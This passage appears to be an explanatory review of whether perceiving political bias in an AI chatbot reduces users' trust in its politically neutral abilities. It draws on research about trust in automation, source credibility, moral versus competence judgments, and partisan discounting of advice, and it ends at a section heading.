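# Does perceived ideological bias in an AI reduce trust in its unrelated abilities?

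## What does it mean for distrust to spill over?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is an AI system trained on text to answer questions and carry out tasks. The same model can explain the arguments about abortion, debug a program, plan a holiday or do a sum. Some users come to think that a model has a slant, meaning a consistent lean towards one political or moral side, and many Americans see the popular models as leaning left. If that impression makes them trust the model less with the sum, their distrust has spilled over. Few researchers have tested directly whether this happens with AI, and much of the relevant evidence comes from older research on how people judge one another and how operators learn to trust machines.

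Suppose a bookkeeper asks a chatbot whether rent control works, and the answer seems to her biased toward the other political side. Later she needs a spreadsheet formula that totals unpaid invoices by month, and the same chatbot offers one. She can paste it in, try it on a few rows first, or write her own.

### Four reactions

A user who sees political bias in a chatbot's answer about rent control might discount only what it told her on that subject. She might also distrust it on nearby subjects, such as the minimum wage or a summary of last night's debate. She might become warier of an invoice formula it gave her, or she might close her account.

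Spillover here means a change in how much someone trusts or relies on a source for a neutral task, caused by what the source did on a value-laden one. A neutral task is one whose right answer does not depend on anyone's political or moral views. Only the doubt about the formula fits this definition. Doubting the rent-control answer is ordinary caution about a source, and doubting the minimum-wage answer is usually sensible too, because a source's political lean on housing is some evidence of its lean on pay.

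The line between nearby subjects and neutral tasks is sometimes unclear. A formula that adds up invoices is neutral, but a spreadsheet that projects how a rent cap will affect housebuilding is not, because somebody has to choose the assumptions, and a slanted source may choose them badly. An experimenter who used the housing projection as the "unrelated" task would mistake the resulting distrust for spillover.

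If the bookkeeper closes her account, she may have found a cheaper rival, worried about her clients' data, or wanted to protest against the company while still thinking its formulas excellent. She may also keep the account without trusting the AI, because her firm pays for only one product. Similarly, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) argue in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* that people cooperate with colleagues they distrust when outside controls protect them or when they have no alternative. We can therefore learn little about spillover from subscription figures alone.

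### Trust and reliance

Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects it to do something important, whether or not anyone can monitor it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, adapted the idea to machines, defining trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. The bookkeeper would not need trust if she could see at a glance that the formula was right.

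Reliance is whether she then accepts the formula, checks it or ignores it. Lee and See describe a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes, including trust, and then to intentions and behaviour. Workload, time pressure and self-confidence, among other things, also affect this process. They cite a study in which a car navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were surer of their own route. Similarly, a bookkeeper who writes formulas easily might drop the chatbot after a small loss of trust, while a novice might keep pasting its formulas after a large one. In Mayer and colleagues' model, a person takes a risk when trust exceeds the perceived risk. The same dip in trust could therefore have no effect on how she uses the chatbot for a packing list but a considerable effect on how she uses it for a payroll sheet.

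People's use of AI and their trust in it often move in different directions. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) describes a survey of more than 49,000 software developers in which use of AI tools rose while trust in their output fell. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*, 84% used or planned to use the tools, up from 76% a year earlier, and 33% trusted their accuracy, down from 43%. Coding is a politically neutral task, so the fall in trust need not have a political cause.

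In a controlled setting, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found the same gap between how people judge an adviser and whether they follow it. Psychology undergraduates answered 30 reasoning questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. On the first four, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. In one experiment, the students never learned which answers were correct. They rated the always-wrong adviser as mistaken more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet 89% of them adopted its answer on the last question, against 90% for the always-right adviser.

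*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological research, describes mismatches between reported trust and behavior in both directions. Some people say they trust a system but don't use it, perhaps because the risk looks high. In one cross-cultural study, people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones but revised their judgments about equally on the advice of either. So a survey that finds lower trust in a chatbot seen as biased does not establish that anyone will reject its help with unrelated tasks, such as writing formulas.

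### Ability, benevolence and integrity

What would the bookkeeper have to believe about the chatbot to trust it less? Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, point out that writers use "trustworthiness" both for a property of a system and for a user's impression of it. Spillover concerns the impression. Mayer and colleagues divide it into three parts:

- Ability is the set of skills that lets a party do well in some particular domain.
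- Benevolence is the extent to which it wants to do good to the person trusting it, apart from any profit motive.
- Integrity is its adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable.

Of ability, benevolence and integrity, Mayer and colleagues tie only ability to a domain. Their example is an employee with strong technical skills whom a manager trusts with analysis but would not send to meet an important customer. They write that trust always raises the question "trust them to do what?", and they expect judgments of ability not to carry over between dissimilar tasks. Integrity seems different because it is a judgment about the whole party. If the bookkeeper decides that the chatbot is dishonest, that conclusion still applies when she works on the spreadsheet, even if she thinks as highly of its arithmetic as before. A lapse in integrity may matter especially to new users,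 since Mayer and colleagues propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before people have had much chance to judge benevolence.

Still, a source with a motive to mislead about rent control has no obvious motive to mislead about invoices. Her distrust of its integrity would extend to the formula only if she thought the source was careless with the truth in general, or could no longer tell which topics its motives affected. Her estimate of its ability could also fall directly through the halo effect, in which a bad impression of one quality affects judgments of others. Psychologists have looked for this effect in political experiments on people.

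Lee and See divide the basis of trust in automation into performance (what it does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it), which correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence. They add that people reason from one basis to another. A user who concludes that a company built its chatbot to promote a viewpoint (purpose) may infer that the company has distorted how it works (process), and from there that its output is unreliable (performance). Each step can seem reasonable even when the user's conclusion about its invoice formulas is false.

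Some philosophers object that the vocabulary of trust doesn't fit a machine, which has no goodwill to extend or withdraw, and that people can only rely on AI, as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues accept that this may be philosophically right, but answer that people treat AI as something they can trust anyway. In one study, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Distrust can also be directed at an AI's designers, since automation carries their intentions even if it has none of its own. The bookkeeper may be doubting the company. That doubt is common, but many people use chatbots anyway. According to KSYL's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, a 2026 round-up of polls, 69% of Americans trust AI companies "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for users, and 49% of adults have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024.

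What could repair trust depends on which part of it was damaged. Sitkin and Roth (1993), in *Explaining the Limited Effectiveness of Legalistic "Remedies" for Trust/Distrust*, distinguished task-specific reliability from value congruence, the sense that the other party shares one's values, and argued that formal rules and contracts address only reliability. Certifying that an AI is accurate with spreadsheets might therefore do little to restore the trust of a user who objects to its values.

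### When is spillover a mistake?

Trust is calibrated when it matches what a system can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds a system's abilities, which leads to misuse, and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them, which leads people to give up useful tools. They use "functional specificity" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes one function of a system from another. The bookkeeper has separate opinions of the chatbot's politics and its formulas if her trust has high specificity, and one opinion of the whole chatbot if it has low specificity.

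People can be very specific about which machines they distrust. Lee and See report that in experiments with automatic controllers, a fault in one controller did not lower operators' trust in others that were similar but functionally independent. That independence matters because it means one controller can fail without the others failing. A chatbot's opinion on rent control and its invoice formula come from the same trained network, made by the same company, so whatever went wrong with one could also have gone wrong with the other.

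So spillover is a failure of specificity only if the functions are independent. Suppose the bookkeeper expected 95 of every 100 formulas to work, but expects only 80 after the rent-control answer. If models that give slanted answers get 95 right, like other models, she has given up good help by trusting it less. If they get only 80 right, the answer was diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence that is more likely if a hypothesis is true than if it is false, and she was right to use it. Her reaction can't show which is the case, so deciding between them requires data on the models.

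Her initial trust in the AI matters too. If she had expected all 100 formulas to work and the true figure was 95, a little irrational spillover would bring her closer to the truth. Such overtrust is realistic, since Jones and colleagues found that students relied heavily on the AI adviser at first and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of its errors. A little unwarranted suspicion may do less harm to people who start out trusting too much.

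Mistaken distrust is also harder to correct than mistaken trust, at least when people notice the system's errors. Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a loop in which people seldom use a system they distrust, so they see little evidence that could restore their trust. If the bookkeeper goes back to writing her own formulas, she won't see the chatbot write correct ones.

### The same answer, two users

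Another bookkeeper reads the rent-control answer and finds it fair, though the chatbot is the same in both cases. Perceived slant is the lean a user believes a source has, whether or not measurement confirms it, and it depends on the user's own political views.

By definition, integrity requires principles that the trusting person accepts. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a party committed to profit at all costs, which may be consistent but will still seem to lack integrity to anyone who rejects that principle. They also note that employees see more benevolence in a supervisor whose attitudes resemble their own. A slant against the user's side should therefore lower trust, and a slant towards it may raise trust.

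There is some evidence that the user's side matters. In the experiment behind *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked with chatbots that had a party identity and either agreed or disagreed with them. People reported less trust in AI after talking with an own-side chatbot that disagreed, or an other-side chatbot that agreed, than after talking with an own-side chatbot that agreed. For the own-side chatbot that disagreed, the gap was 0.495 on the study's trust measure, with a standard error of 0.047. The researchers had not preregistered this outcome. Because the baseline was the own-side chatbot that agreed, the gap could reflect a penalty for surprise, a bonus for flattery, or some of each.

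Averages can hide changes in trust. If a slanted answer lowers trust in a model among half its users and raises it by the same amount among the rest, a study that pools them will report no effect.

### What a clean test needs

To settle the question, an experiment would need to randomly assign people to a slanted or an even-handed model, because people who already dislike AI may be quicker to see bias in it. It would give them a neutral task and measure their behaviour, such as whether they accept a formula or check it, because what people say about their trust can differ from how much they rely on a model. The researchers would also need to know the model's accuracy on the task and keep it equal across groups. Otherwise they could not tell whether people were wrong to rely less on the slanted model.

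Most existing studies have some of these features and lack others. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) manipulated perceived slant by warning people that a model was politically biased. The stronger warning slightly lowered two survey measures: people's willingness to have AI challenge their political and economic opinions again (by 0.20 standard deviations) and their general trust in chatbots as a source of reliable information (by 0.10). Neither measure involves a neutral task. The study by Jones and colleagues has neutral questions, known accuracy and a record of what people did, but it does not include perceived slant.

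Their design would adapt well to testing spillover. Researchers could replace the adviser's track record with a political conversation, then see whether people take its advice on a physics question. The test would need questions that people answer correctly and with confidence, or it may miss any increase in reliance from a shared slant. When the students felt unsure about the last question, about nine in ten followed the adviser unless they had seen feedback on its earlier answers, which leaves almost no room for an increase. When they had answered the last question correctly and with confidence, between 38% and 48% followed the adviser without feedback.

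## Do people separate bias from incompetence when they judge a source?

A bookkeeper who dislikes a chatbot's answer about rent control might think it is biased, dishonest, or bad at reasoning about housing. Each belief gives her a different reason to trust or doubt the invoice formula it writes next. Early research on persuasion did not distinguish these faults.

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students short articles on four controversial subjects and varied the source named at the end. For example, an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine was attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer for some students and to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* for others. Across the four subjects, a net 23.0% of opinions moved towards the article's position when students trusted the source, against 6.6%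 when they distrusted it. Students learned the facts about equally well either way. Four weeks later the gap in opinion had closed, perhaps because students no longer connected the argument with its source. But a student who discounted *Pravda* might have doubted its physics, its honesty or its neutrality, and the experiment could not show which.

### Correcting an estimate or giving it less weight

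Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, separated bias from lack of expertise by asking students to price used cars. They defined expertise as how closely people think a source's reports track the truth, and bias as how far people expect those reports to miss in a particular direction. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is biased but very informative, because anyone who knows about the error can subtract it. A scale that gives a different reading each time can't be corrected this way.

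In the first four experiments, 121 undergraduates saw a standard guide price for a car, an estimate from someone who had inspected and driven it, or some combination of these. The person giving the estimate was an ordinary driver, someone with a little training in car repair, or an expert mechanic. He was also a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller, or independent. Some students judged the car's fair price, while others judged the most a buyer should pay or the least a seller should accept.

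Birnbaum and Stegner modelled each judgment as a weighted average. Leaving out a small term for the student's initial impression, the version that fitted best was:

price = (g × guide price + s × (estimate + b)) ÷ (g + s)

Here g is the weight of the guide price, s is the weight of the source's estimate, and b is a correction for the source's bias. The correction is negative for a friend of the seller, who might overstate the car's value, and positive for a friend of the buyer.

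The main question was at what stage people correct for bias. If students averaged the figures first and then adjusted the result by a fixed amount, a mechanic's bias would matter as much as an ordinary driver's. If they treated the bias as a separate piece of information, it would matter less in a mechanic, whose estimate carries more weight. If they corrected the estimate before averaging it, bias would matter more in a mechanic, because the correction would carry the mechanic's greater weight. In all five experiments the effect of bias grew with expertise, as the last account predicts. Only two of the 70 students who judged fair prices in the first two experiments showed the opposite pattern.

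According to the fitted figures, students judging a fair price treated a $500 estimate as $502 when it came from an independent source, $538 when it came from a friend of the buyer, and $459 when it came from a friend of the seller. Birnbaum and Stegner write that it is as if the student hears the seller's friend say $500 and thinks, "That means $470."

Suppose an expert values a car at 12,000 but is known to overstate prices by 1,000. The guide price is 10,000, and the listener gives the expert three times as much weight as the guide. She should subtract 1,000 from the expert's estimate and then take the weighted average, which is (10,000 + 3 × 11,000) ÷ 4, or 10,750. If she instead left the estimate uncorrected and responded to the bias by giving the expert only as much weight as the guide, she would arrive at 11,000. That figure would still include half of the exaggeration, and it would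 give too little weight to the expert's knowledge.

On a neutral task, she has no bias to subtract. Say the bookkeeper asks the chatbot how long a stocktake will take. She guesses 10 hours and the chatbot estimates 12. A source that leans left or right on housing has no reason to overstate the length of a stocktake, so b is zero. If she gave the chatbot's estimates three times the weight of her own before the rent-control answer, she should still do so and plan for 11.5 hours. If she now weights the two guesses equally and plans for 11, she needs a separate reason to doubt the chatbot's accuracy, such as a belief that politically biased sources also make more mistakes. Whether that belief is justified depends on a probability calculation and on data about models.

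However, the students did not keep the two adjustments entirely separate. When they judged fair prices, the fitted weight of an independent expert was 4.33 times that of the guide price, but this fell to 2.63 times if the expert was a friend of the buyer and 2.77 times if the expert was a friend of the seller. When the guide price was the only other information, bias reduced the expert's share of the final judgment from about 80% to just over 70%. Bias did not lower the weight of an ordinary driver's estimate.

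This drop in weight could be reasonable. A listener rarely knows exactly how much a friend of the seller exaggerates the car's value, so her correction leaves some error. That error affects the accuracy of a mechanic's precise estimate more than that of a driver's rough one. But it applies only to the price. The mechanic's opinion on which bolt fits the wheel should keep its full weight, since his friendship with the seller doesn't affect it.

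Students also adjusted less for bias when they were on the same side as the source. In the fifth experiment, 60 students judged cars from each point of view in turn. They took about $34 off an estimate from the seller's friend when advising a buyer, but only about $15 when advising a seller. If chatbot users behave similarly, those who share a model's slant will correct its political answers too little.

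Birnbaum and Stegner told students which way each source might be biased and why, and the bias always concerned the thing the students were judging. A user who reads an AI's slanted answer about rent control has to work out the direction and cause of the bias herself.

### Biased but honest

The seller's friend in Birnbaum and Stegner's study may be exaggerating on purpose, or he may really believe that the car is wonderful. Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020) tested whether people see bias as separate from dishonesty. Courthouse News reports that in one of their experiments, 169 undergraduates read a made-up story about aid workers making a decision. One of the workers, Roger, recommended sending aid to a place called Rutu, according to Science 2.0's *Fake News Or Just Bias Different From Our Own*. Some students learned that he had worked there before. They thought he was biased and found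 his recommendation less credible, but still saw him as trustworthy, expert and likable.

In the Courthouse News report, Wallace gives the example of a grandmother who says her grandson is the best soccer player around. People think she is honest but don't believe her about her grandson, and they would presumably still trust her bread recipe.

Honest bias and dishonesty also have different effects when a source changes its mind. Mimikama's *Almost as unbelievable as fake news* describes a follow-up study, unpublished at the time, in which a change of position made a biased source more credible but not a dishonest one. Wallace's explanation is that a biased but honest person must have met strong evidence to abandon a position they favoured. Birnbaum and Stegner similarly suggested that a scientist employed by a nuclear power company might be more persuasive than an independent one if he said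 that reactors were unsafe.

If people judged slanted chatbots as the students judged Roger, they would discount the political answers and keep using the formulas. But Roger's bias was unusually sympathetic. The students knew where it came from, it reflected a connection to people in need, and it did not conflict with their own politics. A chatbot's slant usually comes without an explanation. Users who think it picked up its slant from its training text may judge it as the students judged Roger, but users who think a company instructed it to push a view are more likely to see dishonesty.

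### Immoral conduct and perceived skill

People say that morality and skill are separate matters. In a pilot study for *Unethical and Inept* (Stellar and Willer, 2018), 98 American adults considered a doctor who had cheated on his spouse, a waiter who had shoplifted and an engineer who had neglected an elderly parent, and 82% said that none of the misdeeds had any bearing on whether the man was good at his job. Luttrell, Sacchi and Brambilla (2022) also found, in pilot studies about job candidates, that people said they would put competence ahead of morality.

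Stellar and Willer had 490 undergraduates read about men who had done something immoral or admirable outside work, or who had failed or succeeded at something morally neutral, such as learning to swim. On a scale from 0 to 10, students rated the immoral men's ability at their jobs at 4.57 on average and the admirable men's at 7.40. The gap was much smaller between men who failed to learn a new skill (6.29) and men who learned quickly (6.63).

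Stealing from a shop is worse than swimming badly, so this comparison might only show that worse behaviour damages people's impressions more. Lee et al. (2021) describe an experiment that avoided this problem by matching descriptions of moral, social and competent behaviour for how positive or negative they were. Moral information still changed people's overall impressions most, but the experiment didn't measure judgments of skill.

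In another of Stellar and Willer's studies, 150 students rated a past participant whom they believed to be real. Some read that two observers had seen him cheat on a laboratory task to win money. They rated his competence as a student and part-time employee at 4.13 on a seven-point scale, against 5.14 among students who read nothing about his honesty. The gap remained after Stellar and Willer adjusted for how much the students liked him, so the halo effect can't easily explain all of it. The cheating lowered ratings of his social abilities, such as working in a team, more than ratings of his ability to write papers, study for exams and drive a car.

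Stellar and Willer explain the pattern through social intelligence, or skill at understanding and dealing with people. They argue that observers assume someone who cheats or steals must be bad at reading people or following social rules, and so rate him as less competent in general because so much of life involves other people. In one test, 193 adults read coworkers' ratings of either a man's morality or his warmth. The warmth ratings made no significant difference to how competent he seemed, but people who saw the morality ratings estimated his competence at 5.28 out of 10 when those ratings were low and 6.27 when they were high. Their guesses about his scores on social intelligence tests helped to account for this gap, while their guesses about his IQ and exam results did not. However, social intelligence no longer played a significant role once Stellar and Willer controlled for guesses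 about general intelligence.

In their final study, some participants were told that the man was socially very skilled. They rated the moral man only slightly more competent than the immoral one (6.58 against 6.28), and the difference was not statistically significant. Among the other participants, the difference was significant (6.44 against 5.56). The evidence that the information about his social skill narrowed the gap is weaker than these results suggest, because the two gaps did not differ significantly from each other.

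This account implies that moral disapproval should spill over more to some neutral tasks than to others. If the bookkeeper concludes that her chatbot is unprincipled, she might doubt its draft of a tactful reminder to a late payer more than its formula for adding up what he owes.

One of Stellar and Willer's results counts against that prediction. Participants watched a video of a man who had received $40 in an economic game because another player trusted him, and who either split the money or kept it all. They then guessed how he would rank among 100 people at building a tower out of limited materials. The average guesses for the selfish man and the fair one were about 36 places apart, and the gap was similar whether he built alone or with a group. The article describes 1 as the best rank but reports the lower average for the selfish man. Stellar and Willer treat the result as support for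 their hypothesis, so they presumably reversed the scale. If so, people rated a man worse at a solitary practical task because he had been greedy with money, which is close to the spillover that would matter for AI.

These numbers may not apply directly to chatbots. Nearly everyone condemns theft and cheating, but a slanted answer about rent control offends only some readers, many of whom will think it mistaken rather than immoral. Stellar and Willer also described the people being judged as moderately competent or gave no information about their competence. They cite earlier work suggesting that people separate morality from skill more readily when the evidence of skill is strong, and regular users of a chatbot have seen a lot of its work.

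The participants also only gave ratings and did not have to choose whose help to use. MarketingProfs' *Do Consumers Care More About Businesses' Competence or Morality* reports a study in which 382 people chose between a highly competent personal trainer with poor morals and a more moral but less competent one. Most picked the competent one. They already knew how good each trainer was, so the study shows that they would tolerate a moral fault in a skilled provider, but not whether the fault would have changed their estimate of an unknown provider's skill. Zheng et al. (2023), in *When Does Competence Matter*, note that trust researchers usually treat competence as the main source of trust, while social psychologists usually find that character matters more than competence.

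### Why one lie counts for more than one mistake

A single slanted answer could have a large effect on trust if the user takes it as a sign of dishonesty, even though it is not much evidence about a system that has answered thousands of questions. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) explain why in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, using a theory that the psychologists Reeder and Brewer proposed in 1979.

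People assume that a skilled person can perform well or badly, depending on effort and circumstances, but that an unskilled person can only perform badly. They therefore treat one excellent performance as evidence of skill but read little into one poor performance. They judge honesty the opposite way. They assume that an honest person won't cheat in any situation, while a dishonest one will behave honestly whenever it pays or someone is watching, so one dishonest act seems enough to show that someone is dishonest, while one honest act shows little. Kim and colleagues point out that a single home run can earn a batter a reputation as a home-run hitter even if he strikes out afterwards, while someone who embezzles once is still seen as an embezzler, however many years pass without another theft.

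They tested the theory with a video of a job interview. The candidate, a tax accountant, was accused of understating a client's capital gains on a tax return in her last job. In one version she was accused of not knowing the tax rules well enough, and in the other of filing the false return deliberately. Both accusations were hearsay. In a pilot study, students rated her just before and just after they heard the accusation, and either version lowered their opinion of both her competence and her integrity.

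The students did not appear to separate the two faults. However, the video stopped right after the accusation, and Kim and colleagues suggest that students may have expected worse news to follow. The false return was also part of the job the students were judging. Similarly, a user who catches a chatbot misreporting rent figures has reason to doubt its next table of rents, but that doubt would not be spillover to a neutral task.

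In the main experiment, 200 students also saw the candidate respond. She either apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics. An apology generally worked better after the accusation of ignorance, but after the accusation of deliberate falsehood, a denial did more to restore students' belief in her integrity and their willingness to hire her. An apology confirms the fault, and the theory implies that people will forgive a confirmed error much more easily than a confirmed lie. Later research, summarised by Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi, had similar results. Lapses of integrity reduced trust more than lapses of competence did, and apologies were less effective at repairing the damage from lapses of integrity.

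Whether an apology or a denial worked better depended on the accusation when people rated integrity, but not when they rated competence. The integrity ratings accounted for the corresponding differences in willingness to hire. People can therefore become less willing to use someone's work because they doubt her honesty, without changing their view of her skill. If the same is true of AI, a survey that only measures how good people think a chatbot is at spreadsheets could miss that they rely on it less.

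### What a user might conclude from a slanted answer

Whether a slanted answer affects a user's trust in neutral tasks should depend on which fault she sees in it. She is most likely to see honest bias when the lean is predictable and has an obvious, innocent source. The studies of used cars and of Roger both suggest that she will then correct for the lean in political answers and trust the others as before. She may even find the chatbot more convincing when it argues against its usual side. The one risk to her trust in neutral tasks is that she may not know which subjects the bias affects, and so be as cautious about a sum as about a forecast of housing costs.

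She is more likely to see dishonesty if the chatbot seems to be hiding something, such as by leaving out a well-known argument or insisting that it has no political lean just after showing one. People who disagree with the answer may also be quicker to see dishonesty, which experiments with politically opposed advisers can test. Under Reeder and Brewer's theory, one answer that seems dishonest could damage trust for a long time, because later honest answers would count for little. Her reliance on the chatbot should drop most for neutral tasks that she can't check, since she can test a formula on three rows without trusting the chatbot. She might also think less of its skill, as Stellar and Willer's participants did of the cheat's.

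Third, the answer may seem badly reasoned to her, perhaps because it gets a date wrong or overlooks an obvious objection. She would then doubt the AI's ability directly. This should affect her trust in work that seems to call for similar judgment, such as summarising a contract, more than her trust in its arithmetic. It should also be the easiest doubt to remove, because people treat good performances as strong evidence of skill. A few working formulas should restore her confidence if she still asks for them.

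## Do people mark down the unrelated skills of those whose politics they dislike?

Stellar and Willer's participants judged misdeeds such as theft and cheating. The bookkeeper only dislikes a view on rent control that many of her neighbours hold, and she may think no worse of their cooking or arithmetic because of it.

In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) tested whether people judge others' skills separately from their politics. They showed American volunteers coloured shapes and asked whether each one was a "blap", an invented category with no connection to politics.

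### Four strangers and a shape puzzle

In the first stage, questions about shapes alternated with political statements, such as the claim that lowering the voting age would get young people interested in politics. After answering each one, the participant saw how one of four earlier participants, each shown only as a picture of an animal, had answered it. For shape questions, she then found out who had been right. In total, she saw each of the four answer 20 questions of each kind.

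The four sources were in fact computer programs. Two of them agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements, and the other two on only 20%. In each pair, one program was right on 80% of the shapes and the other on 50%, the same as guessing, so a program's politics gave no information about its skill.

Participants then rated how competent each source was with shapes, from 0 to 100, and judged 120 new ones. For each shape they gave an answer, chose which of two sources to consult, saw that source's answer and could then change their own. Marks and colleagues promised a bonus for good performance, so participants had a reason to consult whoever knew most about blaps. Every source was offered equally often, so people with no preference would have consulted each one 25% of the time. The first sample had 97 people and the second had 101.

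| Source's politics | Right about shapes | Consulted, first sample | Consulted, second sample | Rated skill, first sample | Rated skill, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 80% | 33% | 33% | 75 | 72 |
| Like-minded | 50% | 30% | 27% | 69 | 67 |
| Opposed | 80% | 24% | 23% | 63 | 62 |
| Opposed | 50% | 13% | 18% | 56 | 58 |

In both samples, people rated a like-minded source that was only guessing as better with shapes than a politically opposed source that was right four times out of five. In the first sample, they also consulted the like-minded guesser more often. The second sample showed a difference in the same direction (27% against 23%), but it was not statistically significant.

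Shared politics raised a source's rated skill by 12 or 13 points in the first sample, while actual accuracy raised it by only 6 or 7. In the second sample, politics added 9 or 10 points and accuracy 4 or 5. Politics therefore had about twice the effect of the skill participants were meant to judge. However, the sources also differed twice as much in politics as in skill. Like-minded sources agreed with the participant on 60 percentage points more of the political statements than opposed sources did, while accurate sources beat guessers by only 30 points on the shapes. Per percentage point of difference, politics and accuracy had about the same effect on the ratings. Participants were still making a serious mistake, because politics should have had no effect.

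Participants also chose their sources poorly. Five of the six possible pairings included at least one accurate source, so someone who cared only about identifying blaps could have consulted an accurate source 83% of the time. Participants did so 57% of the time in the first sample and 56% in the second, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. Politics explains only part of this shortfall, since participants had also been slow to learn which sources were accurate.

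Marks and colleagues attributed the pattern to the halo effect, or to a habit of consulting like-minded people that makes sense on some subjects and spreads to others where it doesn't. They also estimated how much of the effect of shared politics came from participants rating like-minded sources as more skilled. The share was about 40% when participants chose whom to consult and close to 100% when they decided whether to change an answer after a source disagreed with them. This suggests that people sought out like-minded advisers partly for reasons other than perceived skill, but weighed the answers they received by how skilled they thought the source was. The estimates rest on correlations between ratings and choices, though, so they don't prove that the ratings caused the choices.

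### Who was left out, and what the task could not show

To reach the second stage, participants had to say correctly which of two sources was more similar to them at least 11 times out of 12. In the first sample, 57 of 154 people failed this test, and in the second, 85 of 186 did. Those who failed in the second sample had also done worse on the attention checks, so the test may mainly have removed careless people. Either way, the results describe people who had noticed the sources' politics. The average effect would be smaller across all the users of a chatbot, many of whom never ask it about politics.

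The task was also impossible to learn. In the first sample a random draw decided which shapes were blaps, and in the second the program marked half of everyone's answers correct, whatever they were. Participants therefore had no skill of their own to judge the sources by, and could only try to keep track of how often each of four strangers was right. They may have fallen back on their general impressions of those people. Someone who knows the task is better placed to judge the help they get, as when a bookkeeper checks a formula against the invoice totals she roughly expects.

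None of the four sources was politically neutral, so the ratings can't show whether people marked down sources with opposing politics, marked up like-minded ones, or did both.

The measure of influence also has a weakness because participants saw answers only from sources they had chosen to consult. When a source disagreed with them, participants in the first sample changed their answer 62% of the time for the accurate like-minded source, 58% for the accurate opposed source, 57% for the like-minded guesser and 42% for the opposed guesser. The main comparison left out 27 of the 97 people because they had not consulted all four sources. People may choose an opposed source because they already think well of it, or because they have no idea about that particular shape, and either could change how much they follow its answer.

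### Do people disbelieve their opponents or just dislike agreeing with them?

Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated?*, chose at random whose advice each person would see. In early 2021, around Joe Biden's inauguration, they asked 3,206 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, to rate ten nonpolitical news headlines on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). One headline reported a cardiologist's warning against the keto diet. After rating a headline, each person saw the rating of another participant, described either as a Republican who had voted for Donald Trump or as a Democrat who had voted for Biden, and could then rate the headline again. In both cases, the advice always matched the average verdict of three professional fact-checkers, which was also the answer that earned the most money.

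Zhang and Rand report that Democrats moved less towards an adviser's rating when it came from a Republican than when it came from a fellow Democrat, and 68.9% less when the stakes were low. The absolute gap was modest. Democrats' scores for the two kinds of adviser differed by about 0.08, on a measure where a person who starts two points away from the advice and adopts it completely scores 0.67. Republicans showed no significant difference.

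The Democrats' behavior has two possible explanations. A Democrat might suspect that the Republican is right but find it unpleasant to agree with him. Or she might sincerely believe that Republicans are worse at judging headlines. If little depends on the answer, she will behave the same way in both cases.

Zhang and Rand separated these explanations by changing the stakes. For some participants, the second rating was worth at most $0.01, and for others it was worth up to $10, in a survey that took about six minutes. With $10 at stake, a perfect rating earned $10, one point off earned $8, two points off earned $2, and anything worse earned nothing. If a Democrat is two points away from the advice and thinks it is probably correct, ignoring it out of distaste means giving up the chance of an extra $8, and many people would take the advice for that much money. If she thinks the adviser is incompetent,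 the money gives her no reason to follow him. So the gap between the two advisers should shrink as the stakes rise if people are acting on dislike, and stay the same if they are acting on belief. Higher stakes may also make people think harder or take more advice in general, but that should apply to both advisers and not change the gap.

The gap did not shrink when $10 was at stake. The money seems to have had some effect, since people took significantly more advice by one of Zhang and Rand's three measures, but it didn't help the Republican adviser in particular.

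Participants also guessed which party had done better in 100 earlier pairings of a Republican with a Democrat, and said how sure they were. People in both parties favoured their own side, Democrats much more strongly, and a $10 reward for accuracy did not change their guesses. They were wrong, since Republicans and Democrats in the study were almost equally accurate, with an average error of 2.05 points. When Zhang and Rand then told participants that one party had done better in 17 of 20 of these pairings, participants' confidence in their own side rose by about 12 percentage points if that party was theirs and fell by about 19 if it was not. If they had been protecting a belief they wanted to hold, they would presumably have resisted the unfavourable results more. The experiment did not test whether people with corrected beliefs took more advice from the other side.

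These results count against the idea that people knowingly turn down good advice out of dislike. They leave open whether dislike produced the belief that political opponents have worse judgment. A Democrat could think less of Republicans' judgment because she dislikes them, as the halo effect would predict, and still report that belief honestly when $10 depends on it. Zhang and Rand accept that their data do not settle how the beliefs formed, and that $10 may have been too little to overcome some people's distaste. Separating belief from dislike is still useful, because evidence of skill can change a belief about skill, wherever it came from, but would not change a plain reluctance to side with an opponent.

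The experiment is also a weaker test of spillover than the blap task, because spotting false news is a skill with political associations. In early 2021, many Trump voters believed false claims that he had won the election. Democrats might have concluded that Trump voters were gullible about news without thinking them any worse at unrelated tasks such as sorting shapes. That would help explain why only Democrats showed the bias, though Zhang and Rand did not test this.

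Many Americans think that popular chatbots lean left, so the users who see them as biased against their own politics should mostly be on the right. If Republicans really don't discount their opponents' advice on neutral subjects, perceived bias might do little to reduce trust in AI's unrelated abilities in the United States. Other experiments give less reason to think that conservatives don't discount such advice.

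### Disagreement about abortion and advice about trade

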